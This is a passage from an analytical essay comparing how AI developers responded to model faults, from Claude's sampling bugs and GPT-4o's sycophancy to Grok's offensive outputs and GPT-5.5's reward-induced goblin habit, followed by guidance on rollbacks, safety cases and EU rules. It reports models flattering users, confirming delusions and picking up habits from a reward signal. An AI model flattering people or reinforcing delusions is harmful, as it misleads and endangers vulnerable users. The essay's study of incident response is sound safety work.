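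The most instructive case is the bug in how Claude picks words. To write each word, Claude calculates how likely every possible next word is and picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and added a workaround. Eight months later, engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. But a second bug had been causing the same problem in some conditions, and the workaround had been hiding it.

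A system prompt that suppresses flattery could fail in the same way. Someone shortening the prompt a year later might see no reason for the line about flattery and delete it, without knowing that the underlying model still tends to flatter.

Anthropic also announced too early that the problem was over. On 9 September it declared two bugs resolved (Willison, 2025). Three days later it found that the second bug also affected its Opus 3 model (*Model output quality*, Anthropic, 2025). This time it reverted the change for Sonnet 4 as well, although it had never managed to reproduce the bug there.

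The April 2026 instruction is the closest match to OpenAI's prompt fix. It told Claude Code to keep its final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no harm. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran wider tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. It now promises to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. OpenAI has not described any such testing of its prompt fix.

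### A fault in the weights that OpenAI patched

In 2026, OpenAI found another odd habit that came from a reward signal. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for this personality scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other replies to the same task. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The mentions then spread to replies written without the personality, probably because OpenAI trained on some of the model's own output.

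OpenAI's promises after the April 2025 rollback included a choice of personalities, and this remedy for sycophancy helped cause another unwanted habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI added an instruction against goblins and released the model anyway. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and also banned raccoons and pigeons.

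GPT-4o's sycophancy and GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins both came from training, but OpenAI withdrew the April update and only patched GPT-5.5. It hasn't compared the two decisions. A stray mention of a goblin in a programming tool does little harm, though, and such mentions are easy to count, whereas OpenAI had no way to count unearned praise in April 2025. Reverting GPT-5.5 would also have meant giving up a new model. Counting goblins can still miss the problem, because a model told to avoid them might mention badgers instead. OpenAI didn't publish how often the creatures appeared with and without the instruction.

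### The cases side by side

| Case and outcome | Where the fault lay | Could the developer verify a fix? | A trusted earlier version? | Harm | Release process revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, 2024: withdrawn | Tuning (Google didn't say whether this meant weights or instructions) | Partly, by trying known bad requests | No | Offence and false images of history | Promised extensive testing |
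| GPT-4o, April 2025: patched, then reverted | Weights | No test for sycophancy | Yes, though it also flattered people | Potentially serious for some users | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025: reverted | Instructions | Yes, by reading the prompt | Yes | Racist claims on a public network | Yes |
| Grok, July 2025: paused, then repaired | Code and old instructions | Partly | Unclear, since xAI had changed the prompt the day before | Praise of Hitler on a public network | Rebuilt the system and published the prompt |
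| Claude, autumn 2025: mostly reverted | Code | Not at first | Yes | Worse answers | Yes |
| Grok images, January 2026: patched twice | Safeguards on the image editor | Partly, and outsiders soon found gaps | No clear one, but xAI could have turned the editor off | Severe, for the people in the pictures | None announced in the coverage |
| Claude Code, spring 2026: mostly reverted | Settings, code and instructions | Yes, after wider tests | Yes | Worse programming | Yes |
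| GPT-5.5's goblins, April 2026: patched | Weights | Yes, by counting words | No, since GPT-5.4 had the habit too | Trivial | New tools for auditing behaviour |

The developers usually reverted when they had an earlier version to return to. Their choice depended much less on how severe the harm was. The Grok image editor, for example, caused some of the worst harm but got one of the narrowest remedies. Anthropic published the most specific process changes, although its faults were among the mildest.

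Developers need good reasons to trust an earlier version before they revert to it. The Decoder reports that xAI had told Grok on 6 July to give "politically incorrect" answers. If engineers had restored the version from that evening, they would have removed the faulty code but kept this instruction. OpenAI had a similar problem when it returned to the March version of GPT-4o.

### What written guidance recommends

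The standard advice in software operations is to "roll back first and diagnose afterward", as Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* puts it. The aim is to shorten the time users spend with a broken service.

Google Cloud advises engineers to revert a faulty release rather than write a quick fix. People make mistakes under pressure, so a hurried fix can fail or make things worse. Even one that works can expose other bugs, and it leaves the service running software that nobody has tested properly. At Google, reasonable suspicion about a new release is enough to revert it.

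By that standard OpenAI acted in the wrong order, since it edited the prompt a day before it started the rollback. But the edit need not have delayed the rollback, and OpenAI might have been able to start both on Sunday.

The advice has limits for AI models. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* points out that even a standard emergency measure requires knowing what kind of failure has occurred. Taking a faulty server out of service doesn't help if a bad release is about to reach the next one. Reverting also assumes the previous version was sound, which engineers can usually check by seeing whether the errors stop. Flattery produces no error messages, so OpenAI could have restored a version that was nearly as bad without triggering an alert.

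Research on safety cases addresses the later question of when an incident means that the developer's reasons for releasing the model were wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment among the subjects that still needed research. For systems that keep changing, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the developer compare each new version with the last, monitor measurements tied to particular safety claims, and set thresholds that trigger an alert.

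*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, distinguishes two responses to such an alert. After finding the cause, the developer may only need to correct an assumption or a threshold, or it may have to change the structure of the safety argument, for example by adding a missing claim. The April update needed the second response. OpenAI had never set a threshold for sycophancy that it could adjust, and its promise to test for sycophancy before future launches amounts to adding the missing claim.

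A developer can also put numbers on its confidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating the argument automatically with data from the system in use. Subjective logic divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a common version, if *r* observations support the claim and *s* contradict it, then:

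- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Take the claim that a chatbot points out the main flaw in a bad plan. The figures below are invented.

| Evidence so far | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 tests before launch, all good | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Plus 20 replies checked after launch, 12 of them bad | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

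A developer could decide in advance to reopen its safety argument whenever belief in the claim fell below, say, 0.7. OpenAI had no tests of this claim in April 2025, so it was in the first row. The calculation depends on collecting relevant observations, and here the checks after launch require somebody to read replies and judge the advice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that without a defined way to add such data, even a good safety case "degrades silently" as the system changes. It also recommends using near misses and odd behaviour to update the developer's list of known hazards.

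The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers some of this for the most capable models. Developers who sign it recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work, and agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to believe their grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold. They must also track, document and report serious incidents and take corrective action, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

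The Code would not have governed the April update, since the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers can also comply with the law without following the Code. But the European Commission gained enforcement powers a year later, including the power to recall models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In principle, the Commission could now order a withdrawal that a developer had decided against.

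### Do developers escalate because of publicity?

Some of these cases fit the sceptical view that such guidance matters little, because companies patch a fault while few people notice it and withdraw the product once it embarrasses them. Google went from promising a fix to pausing the feature while critics were mocking its pictures, and OpenAI reverted GPT-4o after users spent a weekend sharing screenshots of its replies.

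But publicity didn't always lead to a stronger remedy. Officials in the UK, the EU, Malaysia and India criticized the Grok image editor, and US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores, but xAI kept the editor running. Gold reports that Musk and X's head of product were then boasting about some of the highest engagement X had ever seen, so the company had a commercial reason to do so.

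Milder complaints don't seem to force a rollback either. Journalists enjoyed GPT-5.5's goblins, and OpenAI kept the model. When users complained in early 2026 that ChatGPT talked to them as if they were in a crisis, OpenAI responded with a newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality*.

Developers have also reverted changes and shelved models without a public outcry over the specific fault. Anthropic reverted a change to Sonnet 4 after failing to find the bug there, although people were complaining about Claude in general. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, before the public had used it.

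Publicity and evidence are also hard to separate. Screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery were some of the best evidence OpenAI had, and Anthropic credited users who posted reproducible examples online with helping it find the faults of 2026. A developer that reverts after a wave of such posts may be responding to the embarrassment, the information or both.

I think a weaker version of the objection survives.

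Publicity probably influences which faults a company deals with first. Silly praise is easy to share, but someone whose delusions a chatbot has confirmed over months of private conversation is unlikely to post a complaint. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, but the restored version continued to encourage some users' delusions through the summer.

Eight public cases from four companies can't settle the matter, because outsiders mostly hear about the remedies that failed, and a patch that worked quietly would not be in the table. If developers made 100 patches and 80 worked, but the public heard about 4 of the successes and 15 of the failures, patches would seem to fail 79% of the time instead of 20%.

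Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, and their first explanations were not always right, as with OpenAI's first explanation of the flattery. Reporters' interviews with employees provide some check on the account of GPT-4o, but the accounts of the goblins and of Claude's faults rest almost entirely on what the developers chose to publish.
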